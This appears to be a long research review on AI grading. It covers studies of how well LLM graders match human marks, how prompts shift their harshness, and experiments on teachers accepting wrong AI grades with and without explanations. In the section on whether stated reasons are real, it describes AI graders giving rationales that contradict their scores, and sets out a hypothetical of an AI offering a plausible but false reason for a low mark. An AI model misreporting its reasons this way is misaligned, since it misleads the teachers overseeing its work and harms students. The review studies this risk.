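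These gaps may exaggerate how wrong the models were. The models used a slightly different rubric from the assistants, and the comparison covers only the 22 criteria that the two rubrics share. The models also had no record of whether a student's code ran. In the main part of the study, they read the files as text and could not see the finished paper or its graphs, which an assistant could presumably open. The assistants may have made allowances for students who had never written code before the course. Without a second human mark for each project, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from generous marking. The study did not test the strongest models, such as Anthropic's Fable, because they cost too much.

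A model that marks harshly can also miss serious faults. Alexander took one AI-written project that had scored well, made seven copies with a different fault in each, and had every model mark each copy three times. When the project used invented data, six of the seven models gave it zero, but Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%. The other six faults barely changed the marks. A false main finding in the headline lowered the average mark only from 95% to 92%. Opus 5.5, which had marked the students harshly, gave the project 82% with or without the false finding.

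Some of the planted faults deserve only a small deduction. A broken reference to a table, for example, affects a criterion worth 1 point out of 108. The models may also have mentioned faults in their comments without lowering the score much. Even so, a teacher can't assume that an AI that grades strictly has checked whether a student's conclusions are true.

### How the prompt changes the marks

Some of the harshness comes from the instructions. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on about 28 students' answers to a discrete mathematics exam. Each model used a strict prompt that asked for complete justification and a lenient one that rewarded valid partial reasoning. Every model's total marks were closer to the human totals under the lenient prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error fell from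 12.66 points to 8.00, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 18.39 to 13.75.

But the correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. If an AI marks everyone too low, a lenient prompt can reduce its average error by raising all the marks, even if the AI gets worse at telling strong work from weak. Sapkota and Murshed added the lenient prompt after seeing that the strict one was too harsh, so its advantage may not carry over to other exams.

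A much larger study shows that it might not. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) used two computer science exams from a Saudi university, one in computer vision with 570 students and one in machine learning with 1,038. They tested commercial models and 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One version of the prompt told the AI to award the minimum defensible score and "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

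On the computer vision exam, prompting the models to be "harsh" graders and withhold credit pushed 14 of the 17 open-weight models to an average error of at least 8 points out of 35, and three of them gave nearly every student zero. The commercial models were less affected. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 points to 4.43, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.86 to 2.75. Most of the added error came from the instructions to withhold credit, since calling the grader "harsh" made little difference by itself.

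On the machine learning exam, the same harsh prompts made seven of the 17 open-weight models more accurate, because those models had been marking too generously. A teacher whose prompt works well on one exam therefore has to test it again on the next. Training the models helped more than rewording the prompts. After Habibullah and colleagues trained five small models on about 3,900 marked answers from the two exams, the harsh prompts changed their average error by at most 0.32 points. The small biology model also did better than the large ones after training on marked answers, but few schools have hundreds of marked answers for each question.

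### Where AI marks come close to human ones

AI graders sometimes agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on short handwritten tests in two mathematics courses in Brussels. Two experienced graders marked the same 30 answers to each of six questions. When they couldn't see the AI's marks, they typically differed from each other by one point out of 10, and from GPT-5.1 by the same amount. Agreement was closer when graders saw the AI's mark first, but they may have anchored on it.

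In about 3% of cases, GPT-5.1 differed from a grader by more than the graders differed from each other. The researchers had GPT-5.1 mark every answer five times, hoping that disagreement among the scores would reveal such errors, but they found no cut-off that reliably separated errors from harmless variation. Teachers therefore can't rely on the AI to flag its rare large errors.

On the two computer science exams, the best models' scores were closer to the average of two human graders than the graders' scores were to each other. In computer vision, the graders differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, while Gemini 3 Flash was 1.64 points from their average. In machine learning, the graders differed by 5.13 points out of about 65, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3.40 points from their average.

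These exams and the Brussels tests both used a detailed marking key. In Brussels, the researchers found that the key mattered most. They split each solution into steps worth two or three points, listed acceptable alternative methods and avoided vague phrases such as "partial credit". An early key gave 4 points for "factoring correctly", and the AI awarded them for any factorisation, even one that didn't help solve the problem. On one question, both graders applied a step that was missing from the key, and one of them agreed with GPT-5.1 much less than usual. The proof course had the same problem on a larger scale, because much of what the assistants knew about skipped steps was never in the rubric.

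Even with a detailed key of ten separate criteria, the large models had trouble grading partly correct biology answers. This may be because students can express an idea about energy in many ways, some of them only half right, whereas a line of algebra is either on the page or not. But the studies also differ in their models, prompts and languages, so this comparison can only suggest an explanation. These tests suggest that a teacher's time is best spent checking partly correct explanations, deciding how many marks a mistake should lose, and checking work that follows an unexpected method.

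### When human graders disagree

All of these studies treat human marks as correct, but human graders make mistakes too. Ten fixed pairs of graders marked the computer vision exam. One pair differed by 0.85 points on average and another by 3.55. On one paper, the two graders differed by 24.1 points out of 35. In six of the ten pairs, one grader was consistently harsher than the other.

Averaging two graders removes some of this noise, but it also flatters the AI. If the graders give 24 and 28, an AI that gives 26 has no error at all when measured against their average, although it is two points away from each of them. Habibullah and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test, which treats the AI as a third grader:

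AI's average distance from each grader − distance between the two graders

Here the result is 2 − 4 = −2, and a negative result means that the AI disagrees with the graders less than they disagree with each other. On the computer vision exam, three Gemini set-ups still did better than a human grader on this test, GPT-5.5 did about as well, and Claude Opus 5 did worse. The test measures consistency with other graders, which is not quite the same as being right. If both graders make the same mistake, an AI that avoids it scores worse.

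On the machine learning exam, the AI's error tended to be larger for pairs of graders who disagreed more (a correlation of 0.57 across 18 pairs). The AI may have struggled with the same ambiguous work as the graders, but part of the correlation arises because the AI's error is measured against the graders' average. Suppose an answer deserves 30, but one grader gives 30 and the other carelessly gives 20. Their average is 25, so an AI that correctly gives 30 appears to be wrong by 5. The researchers could not say how much of the correlation comes from such cases. They found no such pattern on the computer vision exam.

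A gap between the AI's score and the average of two people's scores is therefore weak evidence of an AI error when the two people disagree, and stronger evidence when they agree. The AI differed most from the two biology experts on partly correct answers, and from the two assistants on the last part of the proof. In both cases, the two people almost always agreed with each other.

### Whether the stated reasons are real

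Researchers can use a counterfactual test to check whether a reason is faithful to how the AI reached its score. They change whatever the reason cites and have the AI mark the answer again. Suppose the AI says it took points off "3x − 4 = 2x + 5, so x = 9" because of the bracket. If that is true, correcting the bracket should raise the score. Researchers can also change something the reason doesn't mention, such as the neatness of the handwriting, and the score should stay the same.

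Such tests are difficult to run. When researchers change the first line to "3x − 12", x = 9 no longer follows, so they have to change the solution to 17 as well. They then can't tell which change raised the score. AI marks also vary by chance. In Alexander's study, the same model marking the same project three times gave scores that differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. Researchers therefore need many repeated markings to tell whether a small change in score is more than chance.

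In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, a paper for a student workshop at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) applied a version of this test to 400 marking records from human tutors, not an AI. Ten tutors had marked 100 stories by secondary school students on ten criteria, such as plot and characters, and linked passages in each story to the criteria. The researchers used a formula to rebuild each overall score from these records, then removed either the judgements on the criteria or the linked passages. The rebuilt scores changed substantially without the judgements but very little without the passages. The researchers conclude that tutors may have picked the passages afterwards to justify scores they had already decided on.

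That may be true, but the formula could have produced part of the result. It gives every passage under a criterion the same value, the share of the marks the tutor awarded for that criterion, then averages these values. If a tutor gave 3 out of 4 for plot and linked three passages, each counts as 0.75. Removing one leaves the average at 0.75, however much that passage influenced the tutor. Nobody marked a story again with the passage removed, which would have been a more direct test.

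Habibullah and colleagues found more direct evidence about reasons written by AI. They read the reasons two open-weight models gave for scoring a student's first answer at zero under the harsh prompt. One model awarded points for parts of the work in 20% of these reasons, and the other did so in 43%. In one case, both human graders gave the student full marks. The AI listed steps worth 10 of the 12 points in its reason but gave a score of 0, so the points in that reason clearly did not determine the score. The researchers did not change anything and have the models mark the work again, so this does not show what did determine it. Stronger models under ordinary prompts may contradict themselves less.

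A teacher who reads both the reason and the score can spot a contradiction like that. A reason that fits the score but didn't produce it is more dangerous. Suppose an AI gives a proof a low mark because it differs from the instructor's solution, but writes that the student skipped a step. The teacher sees that the student did skip a step and accepts the mark. If the AI had given its real reason, the teacher would have rejected it, because the course allows other methods. Even if the teacher tells the AI to ignore skipped steps, the next student who uses a different method will still get a low mark.

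Good comments can make this more likely. In the proof course, 13 other teaching assistants ranked comments on students' work by how useful they were as feedback, without knowing who had written them. When both human graders had commented, the AI's comment came first in 28 of 81 rankings, more often than either human's. The same AI often disagreed with teaching assistants about marks, but a comment can be useful to a student even if the mark beside it is wrong.

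A wrong score can also come with a true reason, like the 5 for "3x − 4". Suppose an AI gives 20 wrong scores, and 15 of them come with a reason that is true of the student's work. A teacher who checks only whether each reason is true can catch at most five of the errors. To catch the others, the teacher has to compare the work with the mark scheme.

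## An experiment with wrong grades: what 1,339 Greek teachers corrected

A teacher who compares a student's work with the mark scheme can still miss an AI's error if the comparison is difficult. In an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, Goulas and colleagues made this comparison about as easy as it can be. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed one piece of student work with a wrong score and a list of which parts of the answer were right. The experiment tested whether teachers would correct the score less if they believed an AI had given it.

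### What the teachers saw

Teachers took part online, and half finished within about seven minutes. Each saw an exercise in their own subject, such as mathematics or ancient Greek, with an answer in five parts. A checklist labelled each part correct or incorrect. The suggested score was always 5 out of 10. The survey software randomly varied whether the score was attributed to a colleague or an AI grading system, and whether it was too low or too high. The fair score was 8 in the harsh version, where four of the five parts were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was.

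No AI had marked the work. The researchers built the scenarios with a small group of educators and other specialists, then checked that ChatGPT-4o made similar mistakes. The only difference between teachers who saw the same version of an exercise was who they thought had scored it, so the experiment isolates the effect of the label.

After reviewing the work, each teacher entered a mark from 0 to 10. The main outcome is what the researchers call the grading fairness gap:

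gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

Suppose a teacher sees the harsh version and raises the 5 to 7. The gap is then |7 − 8| = 1. If the teacher had overcorrected to 10, the gap would have been 2.

### Harsh and lenient errors

| | Harsh error (fair mark 8) | Lenient error (fair mark 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap when the 5 came from a "colleague" | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Average gap when the 5 came from an "AI" | 1.58 | 1.81 |
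| Estimated effect of the AI label | +0.30 | −0.11 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.63 to 0.41 |
| p-value | 0.003 | 0.69 |
| Teachers | 677 | 662 |

For harsh errors, attributing the grade to AI instead of a colleague widened the gap by 0.30 points, or about 22%. If the label made no difference, chance would produce an estimate this far from zero only about three times in a thousand. Because the gap measures distance rather than how many teachers accepted the score, the effect could mean that ten more teachers in every hundred left the 5 unchanged instead of giving an 8, or that more teachers raised the mark only part of the way.

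The two averages for harsh errors differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. The estimate is larger because it compares teachers of the same subject in the same county and adjusts for characteristics such as age, education and experience. These adjustments matter because random assignment doesn't make the groups identical. For example, the AI label might widen the gap by 0.3 in both subjects, from 1.0 to 1.3 among mathematics teachers and from 2.0 to 2.3 among language teachers. If mathematics teachers made up half of the colleague group but 60% of the AI group, the average gaps would be 1.5 and 1.7 (0.6 × 1.3 + 0.4 × 2.3), a difference of only 0.2. In the actual experiment, adjusting for subject and county alone gives an estimate of 0.26. The label's effect is positive with or without adjustment, but the 22% depends on the full set of adjustments.

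The researchers found no statistically significant effect of the AI label on how teachers corrected lenient errors, but this does not rule one out. The confidence interval includes +0.30, which would mean that the label did as much harm as it did with harsh errors. It also includes −0.60, which would mean that the label helped teachers correct lenient errors considerably better.

This uncertainty matters for the claim that teachers treat harsh and lenient AI errors differently. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. Goulas and colleagues therefore also analysed all the teachers together, and report that the label's effect differed significantly between the two kinds of error. The separate estimates are less conclusive. They differ by 0.41 points, with a rough 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.96 if they are treated as independent.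 The combined analysis may be more precise because teachers from the same counties saw both kinds of error. Even so, the evidence that the AI label makes teachers correct harsh errors less is stronger than the evidence that this effect is limited to harsh errors.

The study's preregistration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes a comparison of human and AI labels with 600 teachers. The public entry does not mention separate harsh and lenient errors, and it describes the outcome differently, as how close a teacher's mark comes to the first grader's. That change matters little because moving a mark between 5 and 8 one point further from 5 also brings it one point closer to 8. The results also held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

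Teachers corrected lenient errors poorly, and about equally so whether the grade was attributed to the AI or to a colleague. Leaving the 5 unchanged produces a gap of 3, and the average gap was still 1.81 under the AI label and 1.93 under a colleague's name. These averages contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that teachers "fully close the gap" when the AI is too lenient.

Harsh errors deserve particular attention if AI graders often make them. All seven models that Alexander tested gave students' projects lower marks on average than teaching assistants did. But Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, found no consistent harshness or leniency across three models. When Gemini 3 Flash made errors, it more often gave students too much credit than too little.

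### Which teachers deferred more

For harsh errors, Goulas and colleagues also estimated the label's effect separately for different groups of teachers.

| Group | Estimated effect of the AI label on the gap |
|---|---|
| Humanities teachers | +0.53 |
| Teachers with high technological literacy, by their own rating | +0.49 |
| Teachers under 51 | +0.46 |
| Teachers with a master's degree or doctorate | +0.44 |

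All four estimates are statistically significant. The effects were small and not significant among older teachers, teachers with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and teachers with lower technological literacy. For lenient errors, the researchers found no significant effect in any group.

The paper advises caution about these comparisons because some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for younger and older teachers. Three of the four results may also partly reflect the same people, if younger teachers are more likely to hold a master's degree and to feel confident with technology. The median teacher rated their own technological literacy at 4 on a scale from −5 to +5, so many teachers in the "low" technology group probably considered themselves quite capable.

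Public accounts of the study have been less cautious. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article from the university where Megalokonomou works, describes younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The data suggest this, but not strongly enough to justify choosing reviewers by age.

We also can't tell from the group results whether the effect would be larger or smaller among Greek teachers as a whole. The teachers in the sample were 49 on average, compared with 40 for the country's teachers, and 8% held a doctorate, compared with about 2%. If the group differences are real, the sample's higher age would make the average effect look too small, while its higher level of education would make it look too large.

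### Distrust of AI and deference to it

The teachers did not think highly of AI grading. After entering their marks, they rated the supposed grader on its ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and on how well they understood its reasoning. They generally rated the AI well below the colleague. When the error was lenient, the gap was around two points on the −5 to +5 scale for several of these qualities.

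Finally, the teachers answered questions about AI in general. On the same scale, their belief that AI can grade fairly averaged 0.03, their willingness to let it grade averaged −1.03, and their rating of its ethical acceptability averaged −1.33. Among those who expressed reservations in additional comments, about three in four raised moral concerns, such as whether an AI could take account of a student's illness or family circumstances, and one in four raised technical limits.

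According to the paper, 48% of these teachers used generative AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, and 26% had never tried it. But Goulas reports in the Greek newspaper To Vima that only about 13% of Greek teachers use it at least weekly and nearly half never do. The figures may come from different surveys, so it is hard to say how familiar Greek teachers are with these tools.

The low ratings make the main result more surprising. In Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), an interview for the news site PsyPost, Megalokonomou says, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way." On average, teachers rated the AI below a colleague and still corrected its harsh marks less. But this doesn't show that the most distrustful teachers were the least vigilant, because the experiment randomly varied the label, not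 the teachers' trust.

To find out why teachers deferred, Goulas and colleagues ran a mediation analysis. This asks how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here the teacher's opinion of the grader. For each quality, the calculation is

indirect effect = (change in the rating due to the AI label) × (change in the gap for each extra point of rating)

If the AI label raised the ability rating by one point, and the gap was 0.2 points wider for each extra point, the indirect effect through ability would be 0.2.

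For harsh errors, the indirect effect was 0.218 points through perceived ability (73% of the total effect of 0.30) and 0.143 points through perceived responsibility (about 48%). These percentages add up to more than 100% because teachers who rated a grader highly on one quality tended to do so on the others, so the two paths overlap. The indirect effect through comprehension, or how well teachers felt they understood the grader's reasoning, was almost zero (−0.008). Effects through fairness and intentions were not significant.

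The researchers' figures don't fit easily with their conclusion that teachers take a strict AI to be a competent one. They interpret the positive indirect effect to mean that the AI label raised the ability rating and that higher ratings went with wider gaps. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, even for harsh errors, though by a smaller margin than for lenient ones. If the label lowered the rating, the indirect effect can be positive only if lower ratings went with wider gaps. Teachers who thought less of the grader would then have corrected its error less, which is the opposite of deferring to a competent machine. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics might reconcile the two results, but the adjustment is unlikely to change them much because teachers were randomly assigned.

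Another problem is that teachers rated the grader only after they had marked the work, so the marks could have influenced the ratings. The researchers chose this order so that questions about fairness and ability would not influence the marks. But a teacher who left the 5 unchanged might then rate the grader's ability highly to be consistent. A third factor could also affect both. For example, a tired teacher might accept the score and give generous ratings without much thought. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive for this reason. A stronger test would give randomly chosen teachers evidence that the AI is accurate, such as its past record, and see whether they correct it less.

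### What the experiment means for explanations

Teachers could work out the fair mark without judging the student's answer, by counting the correct parts on the checklist and doubling the number. Yet for harsh errors, the average gap between their marks and the fair mark was still about half of what it would have been if everyone had accepted the 5. For lenient errors, it was more than 60%. Making an error easy to verify apparently does not guarantee that a teacher will correct it.

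One reason may be that little was at stake. The student was imaginary, and the only payment was a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey, whatever marks the teacher gave. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the harm of an error. If so, even a few seconds of counting may not have seemed worthwhile. Real marking raises the stakes, but it also adds time pressure and fatigue.

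Teachers may also have left some of the gaps deliberately. A teacher may not think all five parts deserve equal credit, or may be reluctant to give any student a 2. One teacher's comment described a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. Reluctance to give low marks would widen the gap for lenient errors and narrow it for harsh ones, which could help explain why the lenient gaps were larger. This reluctance would not explain the effect of the AI label on harsh errors, since the software assigned the labels at random.

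The gap averaged 1.38 points when teachers were told that a colleague had given the harsh 5, and the AI label added another 0.30, so most of the gap did not depend on the AI label. Every teacher saw a suggested score, so the experiment can't show how much of the 1.38 came from anchoring on the 5 and how much from the way teachers would have marked the work unaided. If anchoring accounts for a large part, asking teachers for their own mark before they see a suggested score could help more than changing what the AI shows them.

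The experiment also doesn't show whether an explanation would help, because the researchers didn't compare teachers who received one with teachers who didn't. The checklist resembled a rubric breakdown, but the researchers did not present it as the AI's reason for the 5, and it contradicted that grade. The near-zero result for comprehension doesn't answer the question either, since the grader gave no reasoning for teachers to understand. An explanation such as "four of the five parts are correct, so 5 out of 10" might have made the contradiction obvious, while "the answer lacks rigour" might have made the 5 seem more reasonable.

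Goulas and colleagues nevertheless recommend making AI systems more explainable and training teachers to spot AI errors. Both could plausibly help, but the experiment tested neither. They also recommend that AI tools signal competence and accountability, so that teachers will examine AI advice as critically as they would a colleague's. This seems to conflict with their explanation of the results. If teachers let harsh marks stand because the AI seemed competent and responsible, making it seem more so could lead them to correct even fewer errors.

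The same researchers have planned a more direct test. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered experiment with about 1,500 teachers. Some would see no AI grade, some an AI grade alone, and some the grade with a one-sentence reason and information about the task or rubric. Some of the AI grades would be wrong, so the results could show whether the reason and information help teachers tell correct grades from wrong ones. The group without an AI grade would also show how far teachers stray when they have nothing to anchor on. But because the reason and the information appear together, the experiment could not separate their effects. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists no results.

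A second planned experiment would replace the label with a working AI assistant. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) registered a plan for 3,000 teachers to mark real handwritten work. A third would mark without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and the rest with an assistant designed to be either fair or consistently harsh. The study could show whether teachers defer to a harsh AI when they can question it. It has no lenient assistant, so it could not test whether teachers treat harsh and lenient errors differently. Its registry entry, from January 2026, also has no results.

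## Experiments that add or change the explanation

The Greek teachers saw a wrong score without an explanation. To test whether an explanation would have helped, researchers must show people the same kind of AI diagnosis with and without one, and few have done this with educators. Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment, presented at a learning analytics conference in 2026. They measured accuracy, overreliance and time separately for each kind of explanation, although their participants judged tutors' praise of students rather than students' own work.

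### Judging praise under five displays

The praise came from 216 responses in a training system where tutors respond to a student who has just solved a mathematics problem. Effective praise is sincere and specific, and it credits effort more than ability. "You kept checking your steps until you found the mistake" would meet these criteria, but "Good job, you're so clever" would not.

The participants were 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for online research. They all first worked through a lesson on effective praise. Each person then judged 20 responses under each of five displays: no AI, the AI's verdict alone, the verdict with a written reason, the verdict with highlighting, and the verdict with both. The order of the displays varied. The verdicts and explanations came from GPT-4. In every set of 20, the researchers arranged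 for the AI to be right on 16 responses and wrong on four. It wrongly rejected effective praise in three of those four and wrongly accepted ineffective praise in the other.

| Display | Accuracy, tutors | Accuracy, online participants | Seconds per response, tutors | Seconds per response, online participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Verdict only | 70.3% | 74.2% | 5.9 | 6.9 |
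| Verdict and written reason | 72.6% | 74.8% | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 70.7% | 76.2% | 11.1 | 12.6 |
| Verdict, reason and highlighting | 72.9% | 76.8% | 11.9 | 12.1 |

People did better with the AI than without it (p = 0.009), by an average of about two points for tutors and four for online participants. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, and both made people slower (p < 0.001 for each). At the speeds measured, a tutor would need about 10 minutes to judge 100 responses with the AI's verdict alone and 17 minutes with written reasons. Adding highlighting to a written reason took little extra time.

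These figures come from the preprint. *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* (Chen, 2026), which summarizes doctoral work that includes the published study, repeats the main p-values.

Explanations could save little time here because people could judge a response in about seven seconds without one. The drawn route in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment likewise helped only on the largest mazes.

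### How much error the AI added

Chen and colleagues define overreliance as giving a wrong answer when the AI's verdict is wrong. By that measure, tutors who saw written reasons over-relied on 75% of the AI's wrong verdicts. That sounds as if the AI misled them three times out of four. But tutors who saw no AI at all were already wrong on 51.6% of the same kind of response, and online participants on 53.6%. Nobody can over-rely on a verdict they haven't seen, so this baseline has to come off first:

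added error = error rate with the AI − error rate without it, both on responses the AI gets wrong

| Display | Tutors' error rate | Added by the AI | Online participants' error rate | Added by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | | 53.6% | |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | +14.4 | 75.5% | +21.9 |
| Verdict and written reason | 75.0% | +23.4 | 79.7% | +26.1 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65.4% | +13.8 | 79.2% | +25.6 |
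| Verdict, reason and highlighting | 71.8% | +20.2 | 83.9% | +30.3 |

With written reasons, the AI added about one error for every four wrong verdicts. For tutors, it added 23.4 points. The verdict alone would have added 14.4 of those, and the written reason added the other 9.

The added error is still serious compared with the tutors' unaided accuracy. Without the AI, they judged 48.4% of these responses correctly. When the AI gave them a wrong verdict and a written reason, they judged only 25% correctly, a fall of nearly half.

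Subtracting averages gives only the net effect. A badly argued reason might have led some tutors to notice an error they would have missed alone. If so, the AI misled more than 23 in every 100 and helped a few of the others.

The statistical test compares the four AI displays with each other, so the baseline does not affect it. On average across both groups, and across the displays with and without highlighting, written reasons raised the error rate on wrong verdicts by about 6 points (p = 0.004). They also lowered the error rate on correct verdicts by about 3 points (p = 0.004), which means less underreliance. Highlighting had no significant effect on either error rate (p = 0.48 and p = 0.13).

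The AI gives wrong verdicts on 20 of every 100 responses and correct verdicts on the other 80. Written reasons would therefore cause about 1.2 extra errors and prevent about 2.5, a net reduction of just over one error, which is too small to distinguish from no effect in this experiment. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about two-thirds of the time, written reasons would make them less accurate.

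People seem to have followed the AI more often without getting better at judging when to follow it. One way to check this is to compare how often their answers matched its correct verdicts with how often they matched its wrong ones. If they matched the correct verdicts much more often, they were telling the two apart.

| Display | Tutors matched correct verdicts | Tutors matched wrong verdicts | Gap |
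|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (verdict hidden) | 74.9% | 51.6% | 23.3 points |
| Verdict only | 79.4% | 66.0% | 13.4 points |
| Verdict and written reason | 84.4% | 75.0% | 9.4 points |

The gap was widest when tutors couldn't see the verdicts, and it shrank in the same way for online participants, from 24.1 points to 11.1 and then 8.8. Some of this narrowing is mathematical, since any gap must shrink as both rates approach 100%. These figures provide no evidence that a written reason helped people spot the bad verdicts.

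The design of the highlighting may help explain its weak effect. GPT-4 highlighted the words it classified as meeting the standard for effective praise. Three of its four errors were rejections of good responses. In those cases it had probably highlighted few words, so the person checking had to find the good part of the praise unaided.

### Why the tutors stayed below 80%

Under every display, people with the AI did worse than the AI alone, which the researchers had set at 80%. Tutors with written reasons rejected 25% of the wrong verdicts and 15.6% of the correct ones, so they spoiled more than they corrected:

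0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is less than 0.8 × 0.156 = 0.125

For every 100 responses, they corrected five errors and introduced about 12.5, leaving 72.5% correct, in line with the measured accuracy. To beat an AI that is right 80% of the time, they had to reject wrong verdicts at more than four times the rate they rejected correct ones, but they did so at only 1.6 times the rate. The ratio was 1.8 for online participants with written reasons, and no display raised it much above 2 for either group.

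Chen's summary compares the teams with an AI accuracy of 88%, which is roughly GPT-4's score on the full collection of praise. The people in the experiment saw verdicts that were right 80% of the time, so 80% is the fairer comparison, and it makes the shortfall look smaller.

Tutors had trouble correcting the AI partly because they found the same responses hard. Without AI, they misjudged 25% of the responses the AI got right and 52% of those it got wrong. The second rate is about what guessing would produce on a yes-or-no question. Some of these responses may have been ambiguous, since the two experienced tutors who labelled them did not always agree. Where tutors lacked the knowledge to judge a response, an explanation would have to supply it, and a reason written to support a wrong verdict is unlikely to do that.

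The tutors could still have done much better. They would have reached almost 90% if they had followed the AI on everything it got right and kept their unaided judgement on everything else.

### Whether the tutors were experts

In Chen and colleagues' study, tutors followed the AI less than online participants did. They made fewer errors when it was wrong but more when it was right. Because it was usually right, their overall accuracy was lower (71.2% against 74.7%, p = 0.024). Chen and colleagues present this as a paradox of expertise, in which experienced tutors overrule an AI that novices sensibly follow.

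But the tutors were no better than the online participants at judging praise without AI. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and none was over 29. Both groups had also just taken the same lesson, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. The experiment compares people who tutor with people who don't, so it provides little evidence about teachers with years of practice. The claim that AI helped one group more than the other is also uncertain, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.34).

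With no explanation, tutors followed wrong verdicts 66% of the time, significantly less often than online participants (75.5%). With only a written reason, the rates were 75% and 79.7%, and the difference was no longer significant. The reasons may have reduced the tutors' scepticism, though the researchers did not test whether reasons affected tutors more than online participants.

Other features of the design limit how far the results apply to marking. The AI was always right on the first five responses, because the researchers didn't want people to lose confidence in it. A teacher who catches an early mistake might check more carefully afterwards, so overreliance may be lower in real use. This has less effect on the comparison between displays, since all of them began the same way. The explanations came from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models may write reasons that are more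 accurate, or more persuasive when they are wrong.

The biggest difference is the task. Someone judging praise makes one yes-or-no decision about a sentence or two, using only general guidelines. A teacher reviewing a mathematics score can compare each line of working with a mark scheme, and has more to gain from an explanation that points to the right line.

### A mathematics grader that shows its steps

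Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) test an explanation of that kind in *Smarter Together*. They describe TC-MAG, a grader for primary school mathematics that divides the job among six AI agents. One picks out the marking guidelines that apply to the question, and another writes a rubric. Two more mark the answer independently, and a fifth settles any disagreement between them. The last checks the others' work and labels the mark as high or low confidence.

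The researchers tested TC-MAG on 2,000 answers from Singapore, using OpenAI's o3 model. For the reference marks, two teachers marked each answer independently and a senior teacher checked the results. The table compares TC-MAG with teachers who marked the same answers as part of their normal work. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. For questions worth two or more marks, it penalises large differences more than small ones.

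| Marks available | TC-MAG, exact agreement | Teachers, exact agreement | TC-MAG, kappa | Teachers, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 93.0% | 92.2% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 86.4% | 83.8% | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 84.0% | 72.2% | 0.96 | 0.79 |

TC-MAG's advantage is statistically significant only for questions worth three or four marks, and it may be smaller in an ordinary class. The researchers chose answers to four-mark questions so that each possible mark was equally common. A fifth of these answers therefore deserved zero, and the teachers gave some credit to 60% of those. In a class with fewer such answers, teachers would have fewer chances to mark too generously.

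Even so, TC-MAG gave the wrong mark to about one in six answers to four-mark questions. The researchers attributed 37% of its errors to rubrics that didn't suit the question and 26% to gaps or ambiguities in the marking guidelines. In these cases, an agent could apply the rubric faithfully and still give the wrong mark.

### What 14 teachers accepted and changed

The teacher study compared staged explanations, which showed the guideline, the rubric and the marker's reasoning for each step, with summaries that gave the main reasons for the mark in a sentence or two. In one example, a student names the correct angle but writes its letters in lower case, and TC-MAG gives 0 out of 1. The summary states that the question requires capitals. The staged explanation also quotes the guideline on labelling angles, so the teacher can check that the rule exists.

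The 14 teachers had an average of 12 years' experience. Each worked through 32 questions, half with staged explanations and half with summaries, and had 15 minutes for each half. They could mark each answer themselves, or look at the AI's mark and then accept or change it.

| Explanation | AI's confidence | Answers on which teachers kept the AI's mark | Wrong marks they left unchanged | Correct marks they changed |
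|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | High | 84% | 43% | 5% |
| Staged | Low | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| Summary | High | 73% | 36% | 13% |
| Summary | Low | 38% | 31% | 36% |

The last two columns cover only the answers for which teachers chose to see the AI's mark. A high confidence label raised acceptance by about 35 points compared with a low one, while a staged explanation raised it by about 10 compared with a summary. Uma and colleagues had predicted that the confidence label would matter more with staged explanations, but its effect differed by only one point between the two types of explanation.

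Like Chen and colleagues' written reasons, the staged format led teachers to change fewer correct marks but also fewer wrong ones. The researchers emphasise the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a teacher was to change a wrong mark than a correct one. It was 11.5 for staged explanations and 4.6 for summaries. The staged ratio was higher only because teachers changed fewer correct marks, not because they caught more wrong ones. With high confidence, they changed 57% of wrong marks in the staged format and 64% with summaries.

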